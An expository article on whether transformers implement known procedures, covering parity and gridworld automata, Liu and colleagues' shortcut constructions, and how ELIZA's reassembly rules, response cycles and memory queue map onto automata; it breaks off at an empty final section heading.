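# Testing whether a transformer implements a known procedure: gridworld automata and ELIZA's reassembly rules

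## What it means for a transformer to carry out a known procedure

A transformer is a type of neural network. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for building large language models. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the training data, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Some researchers therefore study transformers on tasks that a known algorithm, such as a counter or a list of rules, solves correctly for every input. They train a transformer on examples of the algorithm's output, then ask whether the network carries out that algorithm or a different one that gives the same answers.

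Two studies are central to this work. Liu, Ash and colleagues worked out how transformers can track the state of simple abstract machines, including a counter that stops at both ends, and trained transformers on 19 such machines (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, 2022). Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen took the same approach to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that rotates through stock replies and stores some of the user's earlier sentences (*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, 2024 preprint, published at NAACL 2025).

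### How a decoder-only transformer computes

The network takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, single symbols such as 0 and 1. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes a new vector from the stream and adds it back in, so the stream after any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

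A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and "decoder-only" means that it moves information in one direction: position t can draw on positions 1 to t and on nothing later. For each of those positions the layer computes a value vector v and a score s, which measures how well that position matches what position t is set up to look for. In the formulas of Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, the result at position t is

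(exp(s₁)·v₁ + … + exp(sₜ)·vₜ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ)).

This is a weighted average, since the weights are positive and add up to 1. If all the scores are equal, the result is the plain average of all the values so far. If one score is far above the rest, the result is close to the value at that position. A layer runs several of these averages in parallel, each called an attention head.

The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that works on each position separately, with the same weights at every position, so it cannot move information between them. It can store a table. Liu and colleagues show how to map any finite list of numbers to any outputs using four hidden units per entry.

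Designers fix a transformer's number of layers before training, so an eight-layer model applies the same eight layers to an input of 100 tokens as to an input of ten. A recurrent network updates a hidden state once per token, so 100 tokens require 100 updates in sequence. A transformer has no such loop within a single pass. It loops only when it generates text, adding each new token to its input and running again, so later passes can use its earlier output.

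### The parity counter, two ways

Liu and colleagues describe their tasks as semiautomata. A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a transition function δ that gives the next state:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

Here σₜ is the input symbol at step t and qₜ is the state after it. The next state depends on the current state and the current symbol, and earlier inputs affect it only through the current state. An automaton is a semiautomaton with an added rule that assigns an output to each state.

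The parity counter is about the smallest useful example. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two inputs, also 0 and 1. Input 0 leaves the state unchanged, and input 1 switches it. If the counter starts in state 0, it is in state 1 exactly when it has received an odd number of 1s.

The definition suggests an algorithm: hold one bit, go through the inputs in order and flip the bit at every 1. But there is another way to get the same answers. Count all the 1s so far and take the remainder after division by 2. (The running total of all inputs up to a position is called the prefix sum.)

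| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit, flipped at each 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Count of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder of the count | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flipped bit and the remainder agree at every step of any sequence, but they are computed differently. Flipping needs only one bit of memory and must process the inputs in order. Counting can take the inputs in any order, but it needs to store a number that can grow as large as the input is long.

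The choice of procedure affects how many layers a transformer needs. Flipping one step at a time takes one layer per step, with layer t performing the t-th transition, so 100 inputs need 100 layers. Counting takes a single layer. Equal attention over the first t positions gives the count divided by t, but this divisor changes from position to position. Liu and colleagues fix the divisor by adding a padding token at the start. Its value is zero, and its attention score at position t is set so that each real token gets a weight of 1/(2T), where T is the length of the sequence. Attention then gives the count divided by 2T at every position, and the MLP looks up the remainder in a stored table. For parity, this construction uses 8T hidden units, or 800 for sequences of length 100.

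Other methods lie in between. Ten layers could each handle a block of ten inputs. A transformer could also combine neighbouring inputs into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, finishing 100 inputs in seven layers. So if a transformer with eight layers gives correct parities for 100 inputs in one pass, we know before looking inside that it is not flipping a bit one input per layer. We cannot determine from its depth alone which of the other methods it uses.

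These results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Liu and colleagues got above 99 per cent accuracy on every finite machine they tried, but this was the best of 20 runs for each machine, and the training data gave the correct state at every position. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers to give only the parity of the whole string. Even for strings of eight bits, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent, little better than guessing.

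### Same outputs, same function, same algorithm

Suppose a transformer correctly solves 10,000 random parity problems, each 100 bits long. One could conclude that it gives the right outputs on the inputs tested, that it computes parity on all inputs, or that it computes parity by the same steps as a particular algorithm. People easily move from one conclusion to the next, but each move requires further evidence.

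**The right outputs on tested inputs.** A perfect score on 10,000 problems is good evidence of an error rate below about 0.03 per cent, but only for problems from the same source. If the bits are fair coin tosses, more than 99 per cent of 100-bit sequences contain between 35 and 65 ones, and a sequence with 90 ones will practically never turn up. Random testing would therefore not reveal a failure at 90 ones. A transformer that flips a bit at each one would have no special trouble there, but one that counts the ones and consults a learned table may have no useful entry for 90. Liu and colleagues found that their parity models became less accurate as the share of ones in the test sequences moved away from the one half used in training.

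Low scores can mislead as well. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained a transformer on a machine with 12 states, each a rearrangement of four objects. The states fall into three classes of four. Late in the sequence, the model predicted the correct state only 24.98 per cent of the time, but it predicted the correct class 99.96 per cent of the time. Its predictions within the class were close to uniform, so it had almost perfectly learned a coarser machine that tracks only the class.

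Under Liu and colleagues' strict definition, a network simulates a semiautomaton at length T if it gives the correct states for every input sequence of that length. For sequences of 20 bits, there are about a million cases, few enough to test them all. For 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer checking a billion per second about 40 trillion years. Beyond short inputs, showing that a network simulates a semiautomaton therefore requires a proof about its weights. Liu and colleagues can give one for the weights they set by hand, but not for the networks they trained.

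The phrase "at length T" also matters because the one-layer counter needs a larger MLP for longer inputs, so it is a family of networks, one for each length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no single one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths, and that two layers are the minimum. Their argument uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity of n bits this number is n, because every flip changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer of fixed size it grows hardly faster than the square root of n. The proof doesn't contradict the one-layer counter, because the counter's size grows with input length. Altabaa and colleagues point out that a large enough model may solve a task at a single length by memorising a lookup table, so success at one length is weak evidence that the architecture suits the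 task.

**The same algorithm.** We could not tell whether a network flips or counts even from a complete list of its inputs and outputs, because both methods produce the same list. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish behavioural work, which treats the model as a black box, from mechanistic work, which examines its activations and weights. The problem is older than transformers. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a paper on theories of the mind as a computer, considers rival programs that produce the same behaviour and argues that any evidence for one over another must bear on the states between input and output. Cognitive scientists usually have to infer those states, but researchers can record and change every activation in a transformer. At step 4 in the table above, a counting network should represent the number 3 internally, while a flipping network needs only a 1.

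Two computations can use different numbers and still seem to follow the same procedure. Most people would say that a network that holds the count and one that holds the count divided by 200 are both counting. Specialists have disagreed about harder cases, such as modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder. Parity is its simplest case. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how researchers found two seemingly different mechanisms for the general task, named "clock" and "pizza", sometimes within one network. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then studied whole groups of neurons together instead of one by one, and concluded that the networks given these two names implement the same algorithm. All these researchers had full access to the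 weights but disagreed over which differences matter, so a claim about "the same steps" has to name the intermediate values it covers. Some formal accounts of implementation make this requirement exact. However, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), a match with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model implements it.

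### Why start from a procedure one already knows

Researchers can work out what the parity counter should be computing partway through an input, which nobody can do for a language model continuing a news story. Given any input, a few lines of code produce the correct state at every step, and a few more produce the count, so researchers can have the intermediate values of both candidate algorithms before examining the network. They can also generate as many inputs as they like on which the two algorithms should differ, such as long runs of 1s.

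*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two directions for interpretability research: taking a network apart and asking what each piece does, or starting with a set of roles and looking for the pieces that fill them. A known procedure provides the roles, but when a transformer has learned parity or ELIZA from examples, researchers know only the task for certain, not the mechanism. In the artificial models they build to check their tools, they also know the true mechanism and can compare their findings with it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), for example, uses transformers compiled from written programs and then trained further so that their weights look natural while each component keeps its assigned role.

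In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) considered it an open question whether to expect a simple algorithm inside a trained network. Their results are encouraging for small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. They often recovered short, readable programs from these models when the models also handled inputs longer than those in training. Liu and colleagues had been able to interpret only a few simple models, and did not claim that their trained networks matched their proofs. Friedman and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they propose for ELIZA are not exhaustive. Researchers can compare a trained network with algorithms that have already been written down, but training may have found a different one.

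## Writing the intended behaviour as an automaton or a cycle of rules

A specification is the explicit algorithm a model is supposed to carry out, written before anyone examines the model. It must define exactly one correct output for every possible input, which ordinary descriptions seldom do. For example, "a counter that goes up and down between 0 and 3" does not specify where the counter starts, or whether it stays at 3 or wraps round to 0 when it is at 3 and receives another instruction to go up. Until researchers settle this, they cannot mark a model's answers at the ends of the range as right or wrong.

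### A counter that stops at both ends

The gridworld automaton settles it. Its states are the whole numbers from 0 to S, arranged on a line. It has three input symbols: L for left, R for right, and a dash for an input that changes nothing. The transition function is

δ(q, L) = max(q − 1, 0)

δ(q, R) = min(q + 1, S)

δ(q, –) = q.

A left move from 0 gives max(−1, 0), which is 0, and a right move from S gives S. Together with a starting state, these three lines determine the state after any sequence of inputs. "Gridworld" here means one row of squares with no agent, whereas in reinforcement learning it usually means a maze that an agent explores. Liu and colleagues mention another name for it, the elevator automaton, which fits because it behaves like a lift that ignores the "up" button on the top floor.

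Other rules also fit the loose description. One could keep a running total of right moves minus left moves and report 3 whenever the total is higher, or let the total wrap round from 3 to 0. With S = 3 and a start at 0, the results are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | R | R | – | R | R | R | L |
| Gridworld state | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
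| Running total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Total, capped at 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total, wrapping round | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The capped total gives the right answer for six steps and then fails because the running total still includes the two extra right moves. The gridworld automaton discards those moves, so the next left move takes it to 2.

The order of inputs matters in the gridworld, unlike in parity. Starting from 0, R then L ends at 0, but L then R ends at 1. A move can also erase information. If the automaton is at 3 after a right move, it may have been at 2 or 3 before, whereas a parity counter's current state and last input determine its previous state.

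### Templates, groups and replies

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. The program reads its rules from a separate file, the script, so a new script can give it a new subject or even a new language. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that he chose this role because patients assume a psychiatrist has a purpose in asking even basic questions. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

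Most of the script consists of patterns in two parts. A decomposition template contains fixed words and wildcards, where the wildcard 0 stands for any number of words, including none. A reassembly rule describes the reply, with numbers standing for pieces of the user's sentence. Friedman and colleagues give this example:

0 YOU 0 ME → What makes you think I 3 you?

Suppose the user types "It seems like you hate me". The template matches because the sentence contains "you" and, later, "me". It splits the sentence into four groups, one for each symbol in the template: (1) It seems like, (2) you, (3) hate, (4) me. The reassembly rule inserts group 3 into the reply, and ELIZA answers, "What makes you think I hate you?"

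A complete specification must also cover sentences that match several templates. Friedman and colleagues rank the templates and apply the highest-ranked match. Weizenbaum ranked keywords instead, and illustrated the need for ranks with "I know everybody laughed at me". A rule for "I" would produce "You say you know everybody laughed at you". "Everybody" gets a higher rank because its rule can produce a question about whom in particular the user has in mind.

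A template can also split a sentence in more than one way. In "I think you know you hate me", the first wildcard could end before either "you". Friedman and colleagues always take the earliest possible match, so group 3 is "know you hate". If no template matches, the sentence is a null input, and a null template supplies a stock reply such as "Please go on".

The 1966 program would have answered the example differently. It swaps pronouns before matching, so "you hate me" becomes "I hate you". The corresponding template in Weizenbaum's published script is 0 I 0 YOU, which has seven replies. "What makes you think I 3 you" is the third. At the start of a conversation, the program would have used the first and replied "Why do you think I hate you".

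### The response cycle

ELIZA uses a template's replies in rotation. In Friedman and colleagues' definition, when a template with M reassembly rules matches for the i-th time in a conversation, the reply uses rule i mod M, the remainder after dividing i by M. A remainder of 0 has to mean the last rule. The word "sorry" has four replies in Weizenbaum's script:

| Match | i mod 4 | Reply |
|---|---|---|
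| 1 | 1 | Please don't apologize |
| 2 | 2 | Apologies are not necessary |
| 3 | 3 | What feelings do you have when you apologize |
| 4 | 0 | I've told you that apologies are not required |
| 5 | 1 | Please don't apologize |

The cycle is a semiautomaton with M states. A sentence that matches the template moves it to the next state, or from the last state back to the first. Sentences that match other templates leave the state unchanged. With two replies, the cycle is the parity counter. Each template has its own cycle, so a script with 32 templates and five replies for each has 5³², or about 2 × 10²², combined states. That is too many to write out as one machine, but 32 separate counters take only a few lines of code.

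According to Weizenbaum's paper, ELIZA rotates through each template's replies, keeping a number in front of them to record which one it used last. The surviving source code of his *ELIZA* does the same. The paper's sample conversation contains an example. The user's opening sentence, "Men are all alike", gets the reply "In what way". Nine sentences later, "You are like my father in some ways" gets "What resemblance do you see". These are the first two replies on a list that the keywords "alike" and "like" share.

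### The memory queue as a gridworld

ELIZA can also return to something the user said much earlier. When a sentence matches the memory template, which in DOCTOR looks for the word "my", ELIZA answers it as usual and stores it at the back of a queue. When ELIZA later receives a null input, it takes the sentence at the front of the queue and builds a reply from it. If the queue is empty, it uses the null template to reply.

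In the sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". Twelve sentences later the user types only "Bullies", which matches nothing. ELIZA asks whether this has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program produces this seemingly perceptive reply just by taking the oldest sentence from its queue.

To decide between a memory and a stock reply, ELIZA needs to know whether the queue is empty. If the queue can hold at most S sentences, the number in it is the state of a gridworld automaton. Storing a sentence is a move right, a null input is a move left, and any other input changes nothing. Here A, B and C stand for sentences containing "my":

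| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | A | null | null | B | C | null |
| Move | R | L | L | R | R | L |
| Sentences in queue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Source of reply | A | A, from queue | stock reply | B | C | B, from queue |

By turn 6 the user has typed three sentences to store and three null inputs, and one sentence is left in the queue. The null input at turn 3 removed nothing because the automaton was already at 0, so subtracting the null inputs from the stored sentences would wrongly give an empty queue.

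The state gives the length of the queue but not which sentence comes next. To find that sentence, ELIZA can count how many times it has read from the queue. It reads sentences in the order it stored them, so the second read, at turn 6, returns the second stored sentence, B.

### Which ELIZA?

Weizenbaum's own rule for recalling memories was more complicated. It required "a certain counting mechanism" to be in a particular state, but his paper did not say which state. Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, describes this gap as an obstacle to recreating the 1966 program exactly.

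Most later versions of ELIZA were no help, because other programmers had written them from the paper or from one another's work. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) traces the versions academics knew to a Lisp copy, and those hobbyists knew to a BASIC program published in a magazine in 1977. The original code was unavailable until 2021, when Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC program, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT.

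In the printout, the counting mechanism is a variable that increases by one with each user input and returns to 1 after 4. ELIZA reads from its queue only when the variable is 4 and the input is null. The variable starts at 1 and increases before the first reply, so it is 4 on inputs 3, 7, 11 and 15. "Bullies" is input 15. If the user had typed it one turn earlier, ELIZA would have given a stock reply. An exact specification of this program therefore needs a four-state cycle alongside the queue, with a null input moving the gridworld left only on every fourth turn.

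The printout contains an earlier version of the program than the one described in the paper. Lane and colleagues ran it on an emulated IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum used, and found that this version lacked several of the features he described. With the published script, it reproduced the sample conversation except in two places, both of which depended on missing features. The boyfriend reply came out as printed, which is good evidence that the published program used the same count.

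The printout also supplies a rule missing from the paper. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA works on one phrase or sentence at a time, with commas and full stops as boundaries. According to notes published with the source code, these rules cannot produce the sample conversation. When the user types a sentence that begins "You are not very aggressive but I think", ELIZA's reply stops at "aggressive". It can do so only if "but" is also a boundary, as it is in the code.

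### What the synthetic task changes

Friedman and colleagues trained their transformers on conversations that follow made-up scripts rather than DOCTOR. Their code generates both the scripts and the conversations. For their main experiments, they sampled 31 templates, added a null template and gave each template up to five reassembly rules. To produce a user's sentence, the code picks a template and replaces each wildcard with up to ten random words, each a single letter. For example, the template a0bb0 splits the input aaabbab into a, aa, b, b and ab. The reassembly rule c2d5 then gives the reply caadab.

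These are the main differences from Weizenbaum's program:

| Change | What it makes possible | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary is the 26 lowercase letters | Code can generate as many matching sentences as needed | Sentences have no grammar or meaning |
| Ranked templates replace keywords | The whole script is one ranked list | Different words cannot share a response cycle, as "alike" and "like" do |
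| Memory replies rotate through four rules | Every null input has one correct reply | The wording no longer depends on the stored sentence |
| The queue never holds more than four sentences | A gridworld with five states can track it | Longer queues never occur |
| Each reassembly rule begins with its own two-letter prefix | Researchers can tell a wrong choice of rule from a copying mistake | Every reply identifies the rule behind it |

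Using random letters makes the data easy to generate but limits what the results can show about language. English has common phrases and predictable word order, which a model might use to decide what to copy next. Random letters have neither, so a model may make copying errors in this task that it would not make in English.

Rotating the memory replies changes ELIZA's behaviour less than it seems to, because the recovered code was already deterministic. The code turns the last word of the user's sentence into a number with a fixed calculation, called a hash function, and uses the number to pick one of four wordings. The same conversation therefore always produces the same replies. Weizenbaum had written that ELIZA chose the wording of a memory at random, and Friedman and colleagues replaced the random choice with rotation to make the task deterministic. Rotation is still easier to specify,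 and the model doesn't have to learn an arbitrary hash function.

Limiting the queue to four items removes more of ELIZA's behaviour, since even the short sample conversation would break the limit. By the time the user types "Bullies", ELIZA has answered five sentences using its rules for "my" and, by Weizenbaum's description, stored all five. The code that generates conversations also never tries to add to a full queue, so the data test the gridworld's boundary at 0 but contain no example of its right-hand boundary at 4. A model that stops counting at 4 would therefore get the same score as a model with no upper limit.

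The prefixes may affect which method a model learns. In the synthetic task, the first two letters of a reply always identify the cycle that produced it, which makes it easier for a model to work out its position in that cycle from its earlier replies. Replies in DOCTOR can be ambiguous, since "What do you think" appears under both "what" and "was".

Friedman and colleagues also dropped the four-turn count, so a null input always reads from the queue unless the queue is empty. In their main data, reading from the queue also advances the null template's response cycle, unlike in Weizenbaum's code. They adjusted how often each kind of sentence appears. Each conversation favours a few templates, so that some cycles complete, and null inputs are at least half as likely to appear as sentences that are stored in the queue. Without these adjustments, many conversations would hardly use the two long-term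 mechanisms. An average score over this data depends on the chosen mixture, so a model's accuracy on each kind of turn is more informative.

The conversations in Friedman and colleagues' experiments do not use a rule from Weizenbaum's script language that rewrites the user's sentence and passes the result to another keyword, which may rewrite it again. They cite a proof by Hay and Peter Millican that this rule lets ELIZA carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, including one that never ends. They discuss how a transformer could handle the rule by writing out each intermediate sentence, but each reply in their experiments takes only one match and one reassembly.

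## Working out how a transformer could run a gridworld automaton

The obvious way for a transformer to run a gridworld automaton is to compute one state update per layer. As with flipping a bit for parity, each update depends on the previous one, so 100 inputs would take 100 layers. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained had between one and 16 layers, too few to process 100 inputs this way.

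A network can process 100 inputs in ten layers if each layer handles a block of ten. But unless the network uses some structure in the automaton, each layer needs a table of every possible block. With the gridworld's three symbols, that is 3¹⁰, or 59,049 blocks. An even shallower network could store the answers for all 3¹⁰⁰ sequences. Liu and colleagues call a family of networks a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length, T. They look for shortcuts whose width is at most polynomial in T and in the numbers of states and symbols, which rules out giant tables.

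### Combining moves before knowing the state

Each input can be treated as a function from the current state to the next one. In a gridworld with states 0 to 3, a right move (R) takes 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2, 3 and 3, so we can write it as the list [1, 2, 3, 3]. A left move (L) is [0, 0, 1, 2]. Two moves in a row can also be written as a single list. R then L is [0, 1, 2, 2], while L then R is [1, 1, 2, 3]. A network can combine moves this way without knowing the current state, so it can combine every neighbouring pair at once.

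Liu and colleagues use this to run any finite semiautomaton. In the first layer, each position combines its own list with the list one step back. The second layer uses the list two steps back, the third uses the list four steps back, and so on, so the number of inputs each list covers doubles with every layer. A sequence of T inputs needs log₂ T layers, rounded up, so 100 inputs need seven layers and 1,000 need ten. Each layer uses two attention heads to fetch the two lists and an MLP to combine them. The MLP's width grows with the square of the number of states but not with T.

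If the inputs are R R L L L R, then after two layers the last position holds the list for the final four moves, L L L R. This list is [1, 1, 1, 1], because three left moves bring any state to 0 and the right move then takes it to 1. The first two inputs can therefore no longer affect the answer.

### When a fixed number of layers is enough

A single transformer layer can compute parity by counting, for inputs of any length, if the MLP can grow with the length. Liu and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) to find out which other automata have shortcuts of fixed depth. The theorem shows how to break finite automata into simpler parts, much as whole numbers factor into primes. The automata they call solvable break into two kinds of part, counters that wrap round and memory units that hold a symbol until another replaces it. A single transformer layer can run either kind. The parts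 form a cascade, in which each part can use the states of the parts before it.

Their example is a car on a circular track that takes two kinds of input, "advance by i" and "reverse". The order of the inputs matters because the same advance moves the car the other way after a reversal. The network can first compute which way the car is facing at every step, using a parity counter for the reversals. It then changes the sign of every advance made while the car is facing backwards. Order no longer matters for these signed advances, so a counter that wraps around can add them up. The general recipe uses one layer for each counter and two for converting between them, so four layers are enough for inputs of any length.

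The 12-state machine that Zhang and Li's model only partly learned is also solvable. Its three classes behave like a three-state counter, which would be the first stage of a cascade. The model tracked that stage almost perfectly.

A fixed depth can still be large. For solvable automata with four states, the explicit bound that Liu and colleagues derive is 124 layers. This is a worst case, but the doubling method takes only seven layers for 100 inputs. Their width bound grows at least exponentially with the number of states and includes a term proportional to T. Even simple counters trade depth against width. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) adapts the doubling method to counters and computes parity with only 14 hidden units at any length, but it takes seven layers for 100 inputs. The one-layer counter needs 800 hidden units for the same number of inputs.

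Non-solvable automata contain groups of rearrangements that cannot be built from counters in this way. The standard example is a machine whose inputs can put five objects into any order. Five states are enough for such an automaton, because the state can be the position of one object while the inputs rearrange all five. Liu and colleagues incorrectly say that the smallest one has 60 states.

For these automata, they prove that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width works at all lengths unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. The proof allows the transformer's numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of T. TC⁰ circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that their majority gates let them count in a single layer. NC¹ circuits can have a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. One pass through a fixed-depth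 transformer is equivalent to a TC⁰ circuit. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) explains that multiplying a sequence of elements from a non-solvable group is NC¹-complete, so a constant-depth method for it would give one for everything in NC¹.

Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of work an internal OpenAI model had produced by 7 October 2026, lists 40 groups of computer science results, and none includes a proof either way.

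The lower bound concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't prevent a seven-layer transformer from running a non-solvable automaton on 100 inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), limits of this kind also depend strongly on the type of attention and on how numerical precision grows with the input. Real networks use the same precision, such as 32 bits, at every input length.

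### Finding the last wall

The gridworld is solvable, so it has a fixed-depth shortcut. Liu and colleagues found a much shorter one, with two attention layers for any length and any number of states. It starts from the prefix sum, counting a right move as +1, a left move as −1 and a dash as 0. If there were no walls, this running total would be the state. With S = 3 and a start at 0, the six inputs above give:

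| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | R | R | L | L | L | R |
| Gridworld state | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A plain count gives 0 at step 6, but the correct state is 1, because the count includes the left move at step 5, which the wall blocked. If we knew that the automaton was at 0 after step 5, we could ignore the moves up to then and add only the move at step 6. More generally, the state is the position of the last wall touched plus the net movement since. The problem is finding that wall without first working out all the states.

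The solution is to go back from the current step until the totals have taken S + 1 different values, then find the latest step with the lowest total and the latest step with the highest. The automaton last touched a wall at the later of these two steps. It was the left wall if the total was lowest there, and the right wall if it was highest. In the example, this means going back to step 2, since the totals from there on are 2, 1, 0, −1 and 0, which include four different values. The lowest total is −1, at step 5, and the highest is 2, at step 2, so the automaton was at the left wall, in state 0, after step 5. The total has risen by 0 − (−1) = 1 since then, so the state is now 1.

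The method also works on R R – R R R L, the sequence from the previous section on which the capped total failed. The running totals are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4. Going back from the end, the first four different values are 2 to 5. The highest, 5, occurs at step 6, so the automaton was at 3 after that step, and the one left move that follows takes it to 2.

Early in a sequence, there may be fewer than S + 1 different totals, so the algorithm adds left moves before the first real input. These supply the missing totals without changing the automaton's state, because an automaton that starts at 0 stays there when it moves left.

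### Why the later extreme marks a wall

Call the lowest total in the chosen stretch m and the highest M. No input changes the total by more than 1, so the S + 1 different values are consecutive whole numbers and M − m = S. (The printed proof by Liu and colleagues gives this difference as S + 1, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

The stretch is as short as possible, so its first total cannot occur again. Otherwise, we could drop the first step and still have S + 1 different values. The first total must be m or M, because the totals after it have no gaps. Suppose it is M, as in the example. The lowest total then comes later, and we need to show that the automaton is at 0 when that total occurs.

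An ordinary move changes the state and the running total by the same amount, so the state minus the total stays the same. Pushing against the left wall lowers the total but not the state, so this difference rises by 1. Pushing against the right wall lowers the difference by 1.

At the start of the stretch, the state is at most S and the total is M, so the difference (state minus total) is at most S − M, which equals −m. After that, only a push against the left wall can raise the difference. Immediately after such a push, the state is 0 and the total is at least m, so the difference is still at most −m. The difference therefore never exceeds −m during the stretch. When the total is m, the state is at most m − m = 0, and since states cannot be negative, it is exactly 0.

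After the latest step with the lowest total, the total stays strictly between m and M. The automaton starts from 0 and moves without touching either wall, so the sum of its moves gives the correct state. If the stretch begins with m instead, the same argument with left and right swapped shows that the later highest total marks the right wall.

The stretch has to be the shortest one. For example, after six left moves, four right moves and one left move, again with S = 3, the correct final state is 2. Over the whole sequence, the later of the two extremes is the lowest total, −6 at step 6. Adding the net movement since then gives 3, which is wrong because the fourth right move hit the right wall. The shortest stretch begins at step 7, and its later extreme is the highest total, at step 10, when the automaton is at the right wall.

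### Fitting the method into two attention layers

The first attention layer computes the running total divided by 2T at every position, using the same padding token that the parity counter uses. Real tokens get a score of 0 and the padding token gets log(2T − t), so the exponentials of the scores always add up to (2T − t) + t = 2T.

The first MLP maps each total z to the point (cos(πz/2T), sin(πz/2T)) on a circle. Attention scores are dot products, and the dot product of two points on this circle is largest when the points coincide. A head can therefore pick out earlier positions with the same total as the current one. If the head first rotates the current point by kπ/2T, it picks out positions where the total was k higher.

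The second attention layer has 2S + 1 heads, one for each k from −S to S. If several earlier positions have the right total, a small bonus for recency makes the latest one win. The bonus can change a score by no more than half the smallest gap between a match and a mismatch, so a recent mismatch can never beat an older match. At step 6 of the example, the current total is 0, and the seven heads select:

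| Head (k) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total to match | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Latest step with that total | none | none | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | before step 1 |

The second MLP checks each run of four consecutive totals that includes the current one. The runs −1 to 2 and 0 to 3 are complete. The first goes back to step 2, and the second goes back to the extra left moves before the sequence. The MLP picks the more recent run, −1 to 2, and compares its ends. The total was last −1 at step 5 and last 2 at step 2, so the last wall was on the left. The head that found it has k = −1, so the current total is 1 higher than at the wall, and the state is 1.

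For 100 inputs and four states, the first MLP needs 804 hidden units to store its table of totals. This number grows in proportion to T, unless the MLP can compute sines directly. The weights must also get larger as T grows. At T = 100, the scores of a match and the nearest mismatch differ by only about 0.00012, so the network has to multiply the scores by a large factor before attention settles on a single position.

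The second MLP is harder to build because it has to find the smallest of S + 1 numbers. Either its width must grow exponentially with S, or its number of internal layers must grow with log S. "Two layers" therefore means two attention layers. An MLP in a GPT-2-style transformer has only one hidden layer, so a standard model would probably spread this last step over more layers.

The number of heads also makes a literal match unlikely in some trained models. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with eight heads per layer on a gridworld with nine states, for which the construction uses 17 heads in one layer. These models cannot be copies of the construction, though they might divide the work between layers or use fewer heads in a different way.

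### The same moves in ELIZA's queue

In ELIZA's memory queue, R stands for a sentence to store and L for a null input. In the sequence R R L L L R, the first two null inputs empty the queue and the third leaves it empty, so one sentence is waiting after the final R.

Friedman and colleagues propose the two-layer gridworld construction as one way for a transformer to run the queue. Once the network has computed the queue's length, it can subtract that from the number of sentences stored to get the number ELIZA has already read. In the example, that is 3 − 1 = 2, so the next read should return the third stored sentence. The construction only works for queues of up to S sentences, and a larger S requires more heads. For the limit of four in their data, it uses nine heads.

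But a transformer trained on their conversations could use a simpler method, because the queue in those conversations is never full when an item is added. Without a right wall, the state is the current total minus the lowest total so far, counting the 0 before the first input. At step 6 this gives 0 − (−1) = 1. One head in the second attention layer can find the lowest total, whatever the length of the queue.

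### Telling the methods apart

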